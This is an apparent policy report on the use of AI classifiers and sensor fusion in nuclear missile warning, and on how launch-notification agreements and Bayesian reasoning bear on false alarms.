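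A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated. Of all the launches that a calibrated classifier scores at 90% for "attack", nine in ten really are attacks. Engineers can check calibration for common events by counting how often the classifier is right, but they can't do this for nuclear missile attacks because none has ever happened.

Linked sensor errors can also inflate a score. Suppose the same two sensors as before face one real attack and 10,000 harmless events, and both always detect the attack. Software that treats the sensors as independent calculates 0.01 false double alarms for every real one, so when both sensors sound, it shows the officer a probability of attack of about 99%. If the radar in fact errs in a tenth of the cases where the satellite does, there will be one false double alarm for every real one, and the correct probability is 50%.

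The best method in Wei and colleagues' experiment multiplies the sensors' probabilities together as if their errors were independent. This did no visible harm in a simulation with one flight, but in real use, bad weather or an unfamiliar missile could cause errors in several radars at once.

To allow for doubt, their method has each radar's classifier assign part of its belief to "unknown", and this share grows as the classifier's highest score falls. The share is fairly large when the highest score is 0.6 and almost zero when it is 0.99. The safeguard therefore works when a classifier has low confidence but fails in the more dangerous case, when it is confidently wrong.

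### Deliberate deception

Missile designers use decoys to fool radars. Wei and colleagues note that debris is easy to recognise because it tumbles, but decoys resemble warheads in shape and motion. In *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated a warhead and six decoys moving at similar speeds. States test their decoys as well as their missiles, so a harmless launch can look like several incoming warheads.

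An attacker has more reason to make an attack look like a test than a tester has to make a test look like an attack. This endangers honest testers too, because engineers who expect an enemy to imitate a test will train the classifier to give less weight to the features that make tests look harmless, such as an unusual launch site. The classifier will then rate real tests as more likely to be attacks.

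Hackers could also corrupt the data before it reached the software. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, published by the German digital research institute bidt, warns that they could send false data into a warning system or use deepfakes to impersonate superiors in the conference that assesses an alarm. Using two sensors would offer little protection if hackers got into the system that combines their data.

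### Chinese research on fused recognition

Chinese journals have published a good deal of work on recognising missiles by fusing data, some of it by military researchers. *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had co-authors from the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan and a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It describes a neural network that merges several features from several sensors, combines the result with that of the next moment, and repeats this until the score reaches a recognition threshold. In the paper's experiment, the method worked and coped well with noise. But because the process stops at the threshold, an overconfident score would also stop the system from collecting evidence that might correct it.

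*Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* takes the other approach, combining local decisions. It gives more weight to techniques that are reliable and whose results agree with the rest. In simulations, this suppressed individual odd results, which the paper presents as an advantage, and it is one when a sensor is noisy. But in June 1980, the odd result on the American side was NORAD's report that no sensor had detected a missile, while screens elsewhere showed hundreds. A rule that favours agreement could have given less weight to the one correct report.

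In an April 2026 Jamestown Foundation assessment, Richter and Tom treat this research as evidence about China's nuclear posture. They cite a study from the PLA's Korla missile test complex on fusing sensor data to make detection faster and more automatic, and other PLA-affiliated work that uses AI to produce one fused output. They worry that such an output is hard to trace back to its sensors, and that operators under time pressure might simply accept a high-confidence verdict.

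Richter and Tom do not treat fusion as proof that China lacks a two-sensor rule. They would change their minds if they found signs that officers used fused data only as advice, that separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. They found few such signs, though they did find Chinese researchers who take false alarms seriously. Staff at the Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites, and a 2021 article in *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

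The technical papers support a narrower conclusion than the one Richter and Tom draw. Several concern missile defence, where the task is to pick out a warhead for an interceptor to hit, and a mistake may waste an interceptor. Combining all the data into one quick answer makes sense for that purpose, but this does not show that officers would use the same answer to recommend a nuclear launch. Journals also publish algorithms much more readily than armed forces publish the rules for their duty officers.

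### AI in American and Russian warning

Agahi describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated, with software that detects and tracks possible launches and people who interpret the results. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

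In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which seeks out commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for AI that would fuse video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the request as an attempt to reduce confusion in missile defence. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably two. Companies must supply confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, so an officer should be able to trace a verdict back to its sensors. But the system must also pass its output directly to other machines, and the request allows "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows".

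The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not say that the software will feed nuclear warning. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, also wants AI in its network of tracking satellites and interceptors, but for shooting missiles down. The same satellites and radars can serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so software built for one could easily influence the other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, states that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks to manage it being under way.

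There is much less public evidence about Russia. The automatic alarms it inherited from the Soviet system don't need machine learning, so outsiders can infer little from them about whether Russia now uses learned classifiers in its warning centres.

In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That leaves open how much software may shape the warnings on which those humans act. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Arms Control Association in September 2026 that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true" (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

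### Operators who defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the computer could be wrong.

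When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly only about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those who had only the gauges. Students with the computer also followed its wrong advice in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it. Warning officers have far more training than students, and a mistaken alarm has far worse consequences for them. But the students could see the correct reading on the gauges, while an officer given a single assessment that combines data from many sensors may not be able to.

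Military experience also supports this. Messmer notes that the US Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although human operators were involved. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report, which claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN reporting carried in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already flying when officials looked into the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The episode involved no sensors, so it isn't evidence of how accurate AI warning based on combined sensor data would be, but it shows that the military can begin acting on an AI error before anyone checks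 it. A warning crew would have only minutes to check, less time than these officials had.

The bidt article's claim that staff in such a situation "can only believe what the machine delivers" goes too far. In 1983, Petrov disbelieved a report that had passed the prescribed checks, because it showed so few missiles. He did not need to see inside the system. An officer can still ask whether a conclusion makes sense, but a fused system may already have taken the number of missiles into account, and the officer may not know whether it has.

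### The case that AI makes warning safer

People have also made serious mistakes without AI, and better software might have prevented some of them. Agahi suggests that AI could recognise a failing component from unusual patterns in sensor readings. A program could flag a fault like the failed chip of June 1980 in seconds. AI could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 1983, a simple calculation of the sun's position would have given the Soviet crew a reason to doubt the satellite.

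Richter and Tom accept that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working if one fails, and speed up detection. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. Messmer also thinks that AI in early warning could lower the risk of war if it gives leaders more time and they understand its limits.

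This case is strongest for phantom alarms. Warning crews routinely deal with odd sensor readings, so engineers have plenty of examples of glints, glitches and debris, and know how each one turned out. They can train a classifier on these examples and measure how often it is wrong. But they have only a limited number of tests, and no nuclear attacks, from which to teach it the difference between the two. Software that removed most phantom alarms might even make the remaining danger worse if officers came to trust it on real launches, where nobody had been able to check its accuracy.

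The extra time that faster software could provide also has a physical limit, because on Blair's timetable the warning teams must state their confidence before ground radars can detect the missile. The software could give the teams a better-organised picture before that deadline, and perhaps a minute or two more to question it. But it cannot make the radar data arrive sooner, so any assessment it offers in those first minutes rests mainly on satellite data.

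## What do the existing launch notification agreements require?

One government can tell another about a launch a day or more before any satellite detects it, whereas better software cannot make radar data arrive sooner. Nuclear-armed states have five agreements that deal with launch notification, the oldest from 1971 and the newest from 2009. What a warning crew knows in advance depends heavily on which agreement applies.

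### The 1971 agreement and its gap

The first agreement, the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971, grew out of SALT, the American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches and joint action against attacks by third countries. The Americans proposed that each side report nuclear accidents, report interference with its warning systems and announce missile launches in the other's direction. The agreement includes all three American proposals.

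Article 2 requires each side to report accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving a nuclear detonation. Article 3 requires immediate notice of unexplained missile incidents and of interference with missile warning systems. The later launch agreements do not include the duty to report interference, although it is the duty most relevant to hackers feeding false data into a warning network. A state can only report interference that it has noticed, and software that combines all sensor data into one assessment could make interference harder to notice.

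Article 4 requires advance notice of a planned missile launch only if the missile will fly beyond national territory in the direction of the other party. This requirement probably did not apply to the Soviet training launch that alarmed American officers in March 1980. The missiles came down on Soviet soil, so Moscow could reasonably conclude that it owed no notice. Because the duty depends on where a missile is supposed to land, it does not cover a launch that only appears, for a few minutes, to be heading somewhere else.

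### The 1988 agreement

SALT II, a treaty signed in 1979, would have extended the duty to notify to every ICBM and SLBM launch that left national territory. It never entered into force, because President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all ICBM and SLBM tests, whatever their direction. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss this apart from a full arms treaty, and the talks stopped at the end of 1983. In May 1988 the two governments separated the proposal from START, the arms reduction treaty they were still negotiating, and signed it as a separate agreement that month.

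The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on launch notifications requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any ICBM or SLBM launch. If the United States plans to fire an ICBM from California on 10 March, for example, it must notify Moscow by 9 March, naming the launch area and giving either the boundary points of the impact area or the centre and radius of a circle. The notice is valid for four days counting from 10 March, so the United States need not send another if the launch slips to 12 March, but it must if the launch slips by two weeks. It need not report a cancellation.

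A warning crew can therefore compare the track on the screen with the launch and impact areas in the notice, but how precise those areas are depends on the sender. For a submarine, the notice may name only a body of water or a quadrant covering about a quarter of an ocean, presumably because anything more exact would help an enemy find the submarine. The sender also chooses the size of the impact area, with no maximum. The agreement does not require the notice to include the type of missile or the hour of launch. START, which the two sides signed in 1991, added the missile type and also covered ICBMs and SLBMs that carried objects into space or the upper atmosphere, but it expired in December 2009.

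Both governments send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices in Washington and Moscow that they agreed to set up in September 1987. Translators and experts staff the centres, which have come to handle most of the notifications the two countries owe under their arms agreements. A 1989 agreement, published by the U.S. Defense Department, also requires each side to use the centres to announce one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead.

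A fixed channel would remove one weakness of Norway's 1995 notice, because a message to the Moscow centre reaches an office whose job is to handle it. But the centre still has to pass the message on to the people watching the screens, and the 1988 agreement has no rule about that step. The agreement would not have applied to the Norwegian rocket anyway, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not an ICBM.

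### The Hague Code of Conduct

The 1988 agreement binds two states. Members of a group that restricts exports of missile technology drafted the Hague Code of Conduct because they wanted to make launch notification a worldwide practice. They finished it in 2002. The Code is voluntary, and 145 countries now subscribe. Subscribers announce their launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the generic class of the vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also exchange yearly declarations about their missile policies, test sites and the previous year's launches.

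The Code has the most members and the loosest terms. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), it sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets it covers. A subscriber could send a notice an hour before launch, or decide that a shorter-range missile did not count. The Code also requires notices to give a missile's direction rather than its impact area, which the 1988 agreement requires. A direction is much less helpful to a warning crew, because a missile flying east might be heading for the ocean or for the continent beyond it. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not subscribed.

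In August 2026, a month after China tested a submarine-launched missile with little notice, the United States and forty other countries called on all states to announce such launches at least 24 hours ahead. Latvia's Foreign Ministry published the text, which lists the same four items as the Code and adds clear warnings to pilots and ships. The Code sets no deadline, so the statement would add one, but it is not binding, even on the countries that signed it.

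### India and Pakistan

The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, signed in October 2005 and published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each side to give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day window in which it will test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. It also requires the launch site to be at least 40 km from the border or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and the planned impact area to be at least 75 km away. The missile may not cross either line, and its path must stay at least 40 km from both.

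The notification form attached to the India-Pakistan agreement has blanks for the names of the two governments and the dates of the launch window. It also states that the launch site, impact area and trajectory respect the agreement's distance limits, but it has no space for their locations. To learn where an Indian missile would start and land, Pakistan would have to look at the warnings to aircraft and ships, which the agreement also requires.

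Alberque and colleagues point out several gaps in the agreement. It does not cover cruise, anti-aircraft or anti-satellite missiles. They also read it as excluding missiles fired from submerged submarines, although the wording, "land or sea launched", could support a wider reading. One window can cover several launches, which might increase the fear that a state would hide a surprise attack among its tests. The agreement also does not cover space launches or China's missile tests, although India has reason to watch both China and Pakistan.

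### Russia and China

Russia sought its agreement with China because most Chinese ICBM tests flew north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The two governments signed it in October 2009. It covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km, including many whose range is too short for the 1988 agreement, but only if they are launched in certain directions. China announces launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia announces launches to the east, north-east, south and south-east. Both announce all their space launches.

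Notice must arrive between 24 hours and 30 days before the launch, and it remains valid for 14 days. It gives the category of vehicle, the launch area, and the date and time. For a missile it also gives the impact area, and for a space rocket the launch azimuth (the compass direction in which it sets off). Unlike the 1988 agreement, this one has a rule for salvos. It defines launches less than five minutes apart as simultaneous and those within an hour as nearly simultaneous, and a state can announce such a group in one notice. Within 48 hours of a launch, the state must send a second notice confirming the date. The second notice could help the receiving side check its records, but it comes far too late to calm an alarm.

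Each side may launch up to two ballistic missiles a year without advance notice. A crew that detects an unannounced launch therefore can't tell whether the other side has broken the agreement or is using one of its two exemptions.

The direction limits have also become less useful. Alberque and colleagues cite a Chinese test in 2021 of a weapon that travels partway round the Earth in orbit before it descends. Such a weapon could hit Russia even if China launched it away from Russia, and the agreement would not require China to announce a missile test in that direction.

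| | US–Soviet, 1971 | US–Soviet, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Russia–China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | United States, Russia | United States, Russia | 145 states | India, Pakistan | Russia, China |
| **Launches covered** | Missiles flying beyond national territory towards the other party | All ICBMs and SLBMs | Ballistic missiles and space launches, loosely defined | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles from land or sea | Ballistic missiles over 2,000 km in range, in listed directions; all space launches |
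| **Minimum notice** | "In advance" | 24 hours | No deadline | Three days before the window opens | 24 hours |
| **Content** | Not specified | Date, launch area, impact area | Class, window, launch area, direction | Window; assurance about distance limits | Category, date and time, launch area; impact area or azimuth |
| **Validity** | Not specified | Four days | The window announced | Five days | 14 days |
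| **Exceptions** | Launches in other directions | None | None listed | Cruise missiles and space launches | Two missile launches a year; other directions |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Binding, with no end date; 12 months' notice to leave | Voluntary | Binding, for five-year terms; six months' notice to leave | Binding until December 2030 |

### Warnings to pilots and ships

Before many tests, states also warn air and sea traffic. A notice to airmen (NOTAM) marks airspace that will be dangerous for a certain period, and a NAVAREA navigational warning does the same for an area of sea. International conventions on civil aviation and safety at sea govern these notices. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea also requires them three to five days before dangerous activities on or over the high seas.

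These warnings exist to keep aircraft and ships out of the way, so they give the place and time of the hazard but not its nature. Gunnery practice, a falling used rocket stage and an ICBM test might all be preceded by similar warnings. Anyone can read them, whereas states keep their launch notifications confidential. The warnings go to pilots and ships' crews, and the rules behind them don't require anyone to pass them to a missile warning centre.

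Specialists can often work out what a warning means. Suppose a state declares three danger areas for the same morning, one beside a known test site and two further along a straight line across the ocean. The second area is probably where the first stage will fall, and the third where the warhead will land. An analyst could use these areas to estimate the missile's direction and range. Alberque and colleagues propose using AI to collect all such warnings, compare them with launches that states and companies have announced, and build a model that predicts future ones.

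Such a model could be useful where no agreement applies. China regularly issues airspace and shipping warnings for its missile tests and space launches. These fall short of launch notifications, although Alberque and colleagues regard them as notifications in all but name. A notification comes from one government to another and identifies the launch as a missile, whereas an analyst has to infer this from a danger area. An AI system that learned the pattern would only make the same inference faster.

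### How well states have kept the agreements

States keep the notices confidential, so outsiders can't check most of the record and have to rely on official statements and on whether anybody complains.

US-Russian launch notices faced their hardest test when New START, the 2010 treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, broke down. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, Russia stopped attending the treaty's commission and stopped supplying data on the number and status of its missiles, launchers and bombers. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Inspections, which the two sides had paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, never resumed.

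The launch notices seem to have continued. Russia's Foreign Ministry said so in October 2023, and in November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement probably did not require this notice, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. Although the missile was headed for a city, the notice meant that Russia was not attacking the United States, which was what an American warning crew most needed to know.

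The 1988 agreement, which has no end date, separately requires launch notices even though New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) had already stated that the agreements on launches and strategic exercises "remain in force independent of New START". On the day the treaty expired, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) reported that Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, described the notices as part of New START and urged both countries to keep sending them.

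There is less evidence on whether the two countries have observed the agreement since February 2026. Writing in May, Alberque and colleagues inferred that both were still complying because neither had accused the other of stopping. They noted that the State Department's next compliance report, due in April 2026, would provide more evidence. In August the EU consortium wrote that the two countries had been fulfilling the agreement. In November the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Russian officials had restated their commitment to launch notification.

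None of this is direct proof, but the lack of accusations is fairly good evidence, because American satellites would detect an unannounced Russian ICBM test and Washington publicly accused Russia of breaking New START.

The end of New START removed information that helps analysts interpret a launch. An American analyst who sees a missile rise from an unexpected place now has older data about which missiles Russia keeps there, though most of this loss dates from 2023. The treaty also barred each country from interfering with the satellites and other means the other side used to monitor compliance. Now that this protection is gone, the 1971 duty to report interference with warning systems matters more, though it is weaker than a ban on interference.

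The Hague Code has a worse record. Russia began sending notices under it in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not doing the same. The United States had been waiting for two US-Russian memoranda of 2000 on exchanging launch information, which never took effect. In 2010 it agreed to announce most of its ballistic missile tests and satellite launches, partly to persuade Russia to resume, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Alberque and colleagues call compliance with the Code spotty and think that outsiders cannot judge how well Russia or the United States has kept to it since. The EU consortium treats both as meeting their obligations.

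India and Pakistan still maintain their agreement, but each complains about how the other applies it. Alberque drew on interviews with senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad between 2022 and 2025. Each side claimed that the other had failed to announce some launches, including tests of long-range and submarine missiles. The complaints about submarine missiles may partly reflect the agreement's unclear wording, since a government could read it as excluding them. The agreement survived the two countries' military crisis of spring 2025, and the Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that they still maintained it.

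There are no comparable public complaints about the Russia-China agreement. The two countries extended it in 2020, when China's State Council (2020) announced that the agreement, due to expire on 16 December of that year, would run for another ten years. Russia's Foreign Ministry told TASS at the time that the agreement had "proven to be efficient". The extension is stronger evidence than a ministry's praise for its own agreement, because Moscow would have had little reason to renew on the same terms if China had often failed to announce missiles flying towards Russia.

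### Why the narrow agreements have lasted

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. They base this on only three bilateral launch agreements, but the details of those agreements suggest why it might be true.

One reason is that each party can check the other. If Russia failed to announce an ICBM test, the United States would see the launch from its own satellites and could protest or withhold its next notice. Most of the Hague Code's 145 subscribers have neither long-range missiles nor satellites that could detect an unannounced launch. A quarrel between two members can also deprive all the others of information, as happened in 2008, when Russia stopped its notices over a complaint about the United States.

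Bilateral agreements also tend to begin with a specific worry. Russia wanted notice of Chinese tests because missiles were flying towards it. India and Pakistan agreed in 1999 to negotiate theirs, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. A state that depends on the other side's notices has a reason to keep sending its own, and it gives up little by doing so, because a notice does not require inspectors or the disclosure of a missile's design.

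Keeping launch notices separate from larger bargains seems to have mattered at least as much. The SALT II version was part of an arms treaty and failed with it, while the 1988 version was a separate agreement and was still in force after START and New START had expired. Alberque and colleagues see a similar advantage in the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which the two navies negotiated and carry out themselves, largely shielded from political disputes.

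The India-Pakistan agreement weakens the argument, however. It is narrow and bilateral, and it has lasted, but the two governments still accuse each other of failing to send notices. Narrow terms may help an agreement survive without ensuring that states fully comply. They also leave many launches uncovered. China's ICBM test over the Pacific in September 2024 did not fly in any of the directions listed in its agreement with Russia, and China has no launch agreement with the United States.

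Washington has proposed widening participation to all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) while limiting the subject to launch notification. The five had not agreed to this by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 19 November, after meeting in Shenzhen, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

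## How far does advance notice change the odds that a launch is an attack?

A launch notice helps a warning crew only if someone compares it with the launch on the screen. Under the existing agreements, the receiving state decides how to make that comparison and how much weight to give the result.

### Matching a launch with a notice

The *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (White House, 2000) already contains a usable list of things to compare. The memorandum set out plans for a joint centre for exchanging warning data, which never opened. Its form for reporting detected launches has seven items: the launch time to the minute, the launch point, the generic type of missile, the heading in whole degrees, the impact area, the expected time of impact, and whether there was one launch or several.

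A crew could check a launch against a notice with much the same list. Suppose Russia has announced one ICBM launch from Plesetsk, its northern test site, towards Kamchatka between 10 and 13 March, and a satellite detects a plume on 11 March. The crew, or a program it uses, searches for notices whose launch area covers the plume's location and whose window is still open. If it finds one, it checks the heading against the notice, then the forecast impact point, then the type and number of missiles.

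If every item in the notice agrees with the observed launch within the limits of measurement, the result is a notice match. If the place and day fit but two missiles are flying instead of one, it is a partial match, and the crew needs to know which item didn't fit. If no notice fits the place and time, there is no match. Items missing from the notice, such as the missile type in a notice under the 1988 agreement, should count as unknown, not as agreement. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 would probably have been a partial match, since the launch site and the two-month period fitted but the computer had classified the rocket as a weapon.

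Someone has to decide how closely a launch must match its notice. An error of one degree in heading shifts the impact point of a missile flying 8,000 km by roughly 100 km. If the limits are too tight, measurement error will make honest tests fail the check, but if they are too loose, an attack could pass by chance. Long notice windows also make a chance match more likely. With notices that stay valid for four days, a state that tested 50 missiles a year, as the Soviet Union did around 1980, could have had a notice open on as many as 200 days. The date alone would rule out very little, so the check has to rely mostly on the launch site, heading and impact point.

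The crew also receives these items at different times. On Blair's timetable, the warning teams must say how confident they are while the heading may still be changing and before radars can refine the impact forecast, so any match they report by then is provisional.

American officers already do something similar with their own side's launches. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed sorts planned domestic and cooperative launches by whether sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. It puts research rockets in a separate category, for launches that sensors might detect but aren't expected to.

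### The arithmetic of a match

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a match should change the crew's estimate. It takes the odds of an attack before the new evidence and multiplies them by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence in an attack ÷ chance of this evidence in a test)

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of tests, and that in calm times one launch in 10,000 is an attack. Out of 10,000 launches, the classifier would flag about 100 tests and almost certainly the one attack, so a flagged launch would have only about a 1% chance of being an attack.

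Suppose that in a crisis, one launch in 100 is an attack. Out of 10,000 launches, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are tests. The classifier flags 99 of the attacks and 99 of the tests, so a flagged launch now has a 50% chance of being an attack. The software is as accurate as before, so the change comes entirely from the starting odds.

If 95% of tests match a launch notice and 1% of attacks match one by chance, about 94 of the 99 flagged tests and one of the 99 flagged attacks will match. The chance that a matching launch is an attack therefore falls from 50% to about 1%. The other 103 flagged launches are five tests and 98 attacks, so the chance that a launch without a match is an attack rises to about 95%.

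If states announce only half of their tests, the launches that match an announcement consist of one attack and about 50 tests, so the chance that one of them is an attack is about 2%. The launches that match no announcement consist of 98 attacks and about 50 tests, so the chance is about 66%.

| Illustrative case | Flagged, notices not yet checked | Flagged, notice match | Flagged, no match |
|---|---|---|---|
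| **Calm, 95% of tests announced** | 1% | 0.01% | 16% |
| **Calm, half of tests announced** | 1% | 0.02% | 2% |
| **Crisis, 95% of tests announced** | 50% | 1% | 95% |
| **Crisis, half of tests announced** | 50% | 2% | 66% |

The example assumes that states are as likely to announce the tests that fool the classifier as any others, which may be too optimistic. A new missile on an unusual path is hard to classify, and a state may also prefer to keep such a test quiet. If states announced 95% of all tests but only half of those that the classifier flags, the example's figures for a 50% announcement rate would apply.

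Nobody can measure the starting odds either. Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift implies that American crews detect 10,000 launches in between six months and two years. Most of these are probably short-range, and since no state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, one in 10,000 is far too high as the odds that any one of them is an attack. There is hardly any data on launches during a crisis. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how to treat warning signals, warns that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy", and asks how decision-makers should allow for this when they risk starting an accidental nuclear war.

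Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) had the same problem in the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, which models how a false alarm could start a war. They needed the probability that leaders would launch missiles after a false alarm had reached the highest level. They found one relevant case for calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, and none for crises, so for crises they treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely.

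With the illustrative rates, a match between a launch and its notice divides the odds of an attack by 95, whatever the odds were beforehand. A crew unsure whether to start from 10% or 70% still knows that a match makes an attack much less likely, although the final percentage depends on the starting one.

### Calm, crisis and the missing notice

When a launch matches an advance notice, the odds that it is an attack fall by the same factor in calm and in crisis, but in calm this rarely changes a decision. Officers would probably dismiss a launch with a 1% chance of being an attack even without a notice. In a crisis, a match lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to about 1%, which could decide whether anyone wakes the president.

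Advance notice matters more under crisis procedures. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD could relax its two-sensor rule during a crisis and accept an indication from one type of sensor, because officers treated political tension as evidence. A real test might then lead to a high-confidence warning before radar had tracked the missile far enough to forecast where it would land.

Crews can also match a launch to its notice quickly. Barrett and colleagues assume that crews take between one and six minutes to resolve a routine alarm, and they estimate that a submarine attack could leave Russian leaders almost no time to decide. In their model, an alarm that officers can't resolve in time during a crisis counts as a more serious indication of attack. A crew that could look up a notice in seconds could resolve an alarm caused by a real test before that happened.

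A state that tests without notice risks having its test mistaken for an attack, especially when most tests are announced. Stars and Stripes' *Atop the world* quotes Castle, an officer at the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland: "To my knowledge, we've never detected something we didn't know was coming." Some of that knowledge presumably came from intelligence and not from notices, and one officer can't speak for the whole network. But a surprise launch would stand out immediately to a crew used to knowing in advance. In the illustrative calm case, if states announce 95% of their tests, the chance that a launch is an attack rises from 1% to 16% when it matches no notice. If they announce only half, the chance barely rises.

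When states announce more of their tests, each unannounced test looks more like an attack to the crew, but there are far fewer of them, so better notice does not make the world more dangerous. In the crisis example, if states announce half of their tests, about 50 of the 99 flagged tests have no notice to explain them. If states announce 95%, about five are unexplained. The remaining risk is concentrated in rare lapses, such as when a clerk forgets to send a notice or a launch happens after its announced window.

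The rates also differ between states. If a government never announces its tests, the lack of a notice before one of its launches does not change the odds that the launch is an attack, and a crew that applied the 95% rate to that government would badly overestimate the danger.

Advance notice is almost useless against a false alarm when there is no missile. Suppose, again for illustration, that an alarm in a crisis is equally likely to come from an attack, a test or a fault in the warning system. If the crew finds no notice, the chance of a test drops from a third to about 2%, while the chances of an attack and a fault each rise to about 49%. The crew has all but ruled out a test but still doesn't know whether a missile exists, and can find out only from its sensors.

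### Giving the notices to the model or checking them separately

Engineers could give the notices to the classifier as another input, alongside the plume's brightness and the heading, so that its score already took them into account. Or the classifier could score the launch from sensor data alone, and an officer or a separate program could then check for a matching notice.

If the model received the notices, it could learn how much weight to give a partial match, for instance that a small error in the launch point is common for submarines and rare for silos. The crew would also not have to combine two results under pressure, which people do badly when they have to weigh probabilities.

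An AI model could learn to rely too heavily on launch notices because of its training data. Engineers would train it on real tests, many of them announced, and on simulated attacks without notices. The easiest way for the model to separate the two would be to treat a notice as proof of a test and a missing notice as proof of an attack. It might then give an unannounced test a score close to 1 for "attack" even if the sensor readings looked harmless, and give a low score to an attack that an enemy had announced as a test. Engineers could add simulated attacks with false notices, but they would have to guess how many to include, and the officer reading the score would not know what they had guessed.

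If a separate check compares the launch with the advance notice, the officer gets two results, such as a classifier score of 0.97 for "attack" and a match with the notice on five of six items. Superiors can read and change the estimated rates that convert a match into new odds. Hackers who corrupted the classifier would not automatically gain access to the file of notices, and a fault in one system would not disable the other.

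NORAD's use of political tension is probably the nearest precedent for counting a missing notice as evidence of an attack. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair, who wrote that the command "in effect assigned equal weight" to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them were enough for high confidence. Blair warned that tension and a false alarm from one sensor could together convince NORAD that an attack was under way. Tension could therefore take the place of a second sensor, even though it is context rather than a measurement. A missing notice is also context, and in a verdict that combines all the evidence, it could make up for a radar confirmation that never arrived without anyone who read the verdict noticing.

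Mixing context with sensor data also makes it easy to count the same fact twice. In the illustrative example, the move from calm to crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100. If the model has already allowed for the crisis and the officer allows for it again, an estimate of 50% becomes 99%. Counting a notice twice makes the estimate too low. If the model has already allowed for a launch matching its notice and the officer allows for the match again, 1% becomes about 0.01%, and the crew might stop watching a missile that it should still be tracking.

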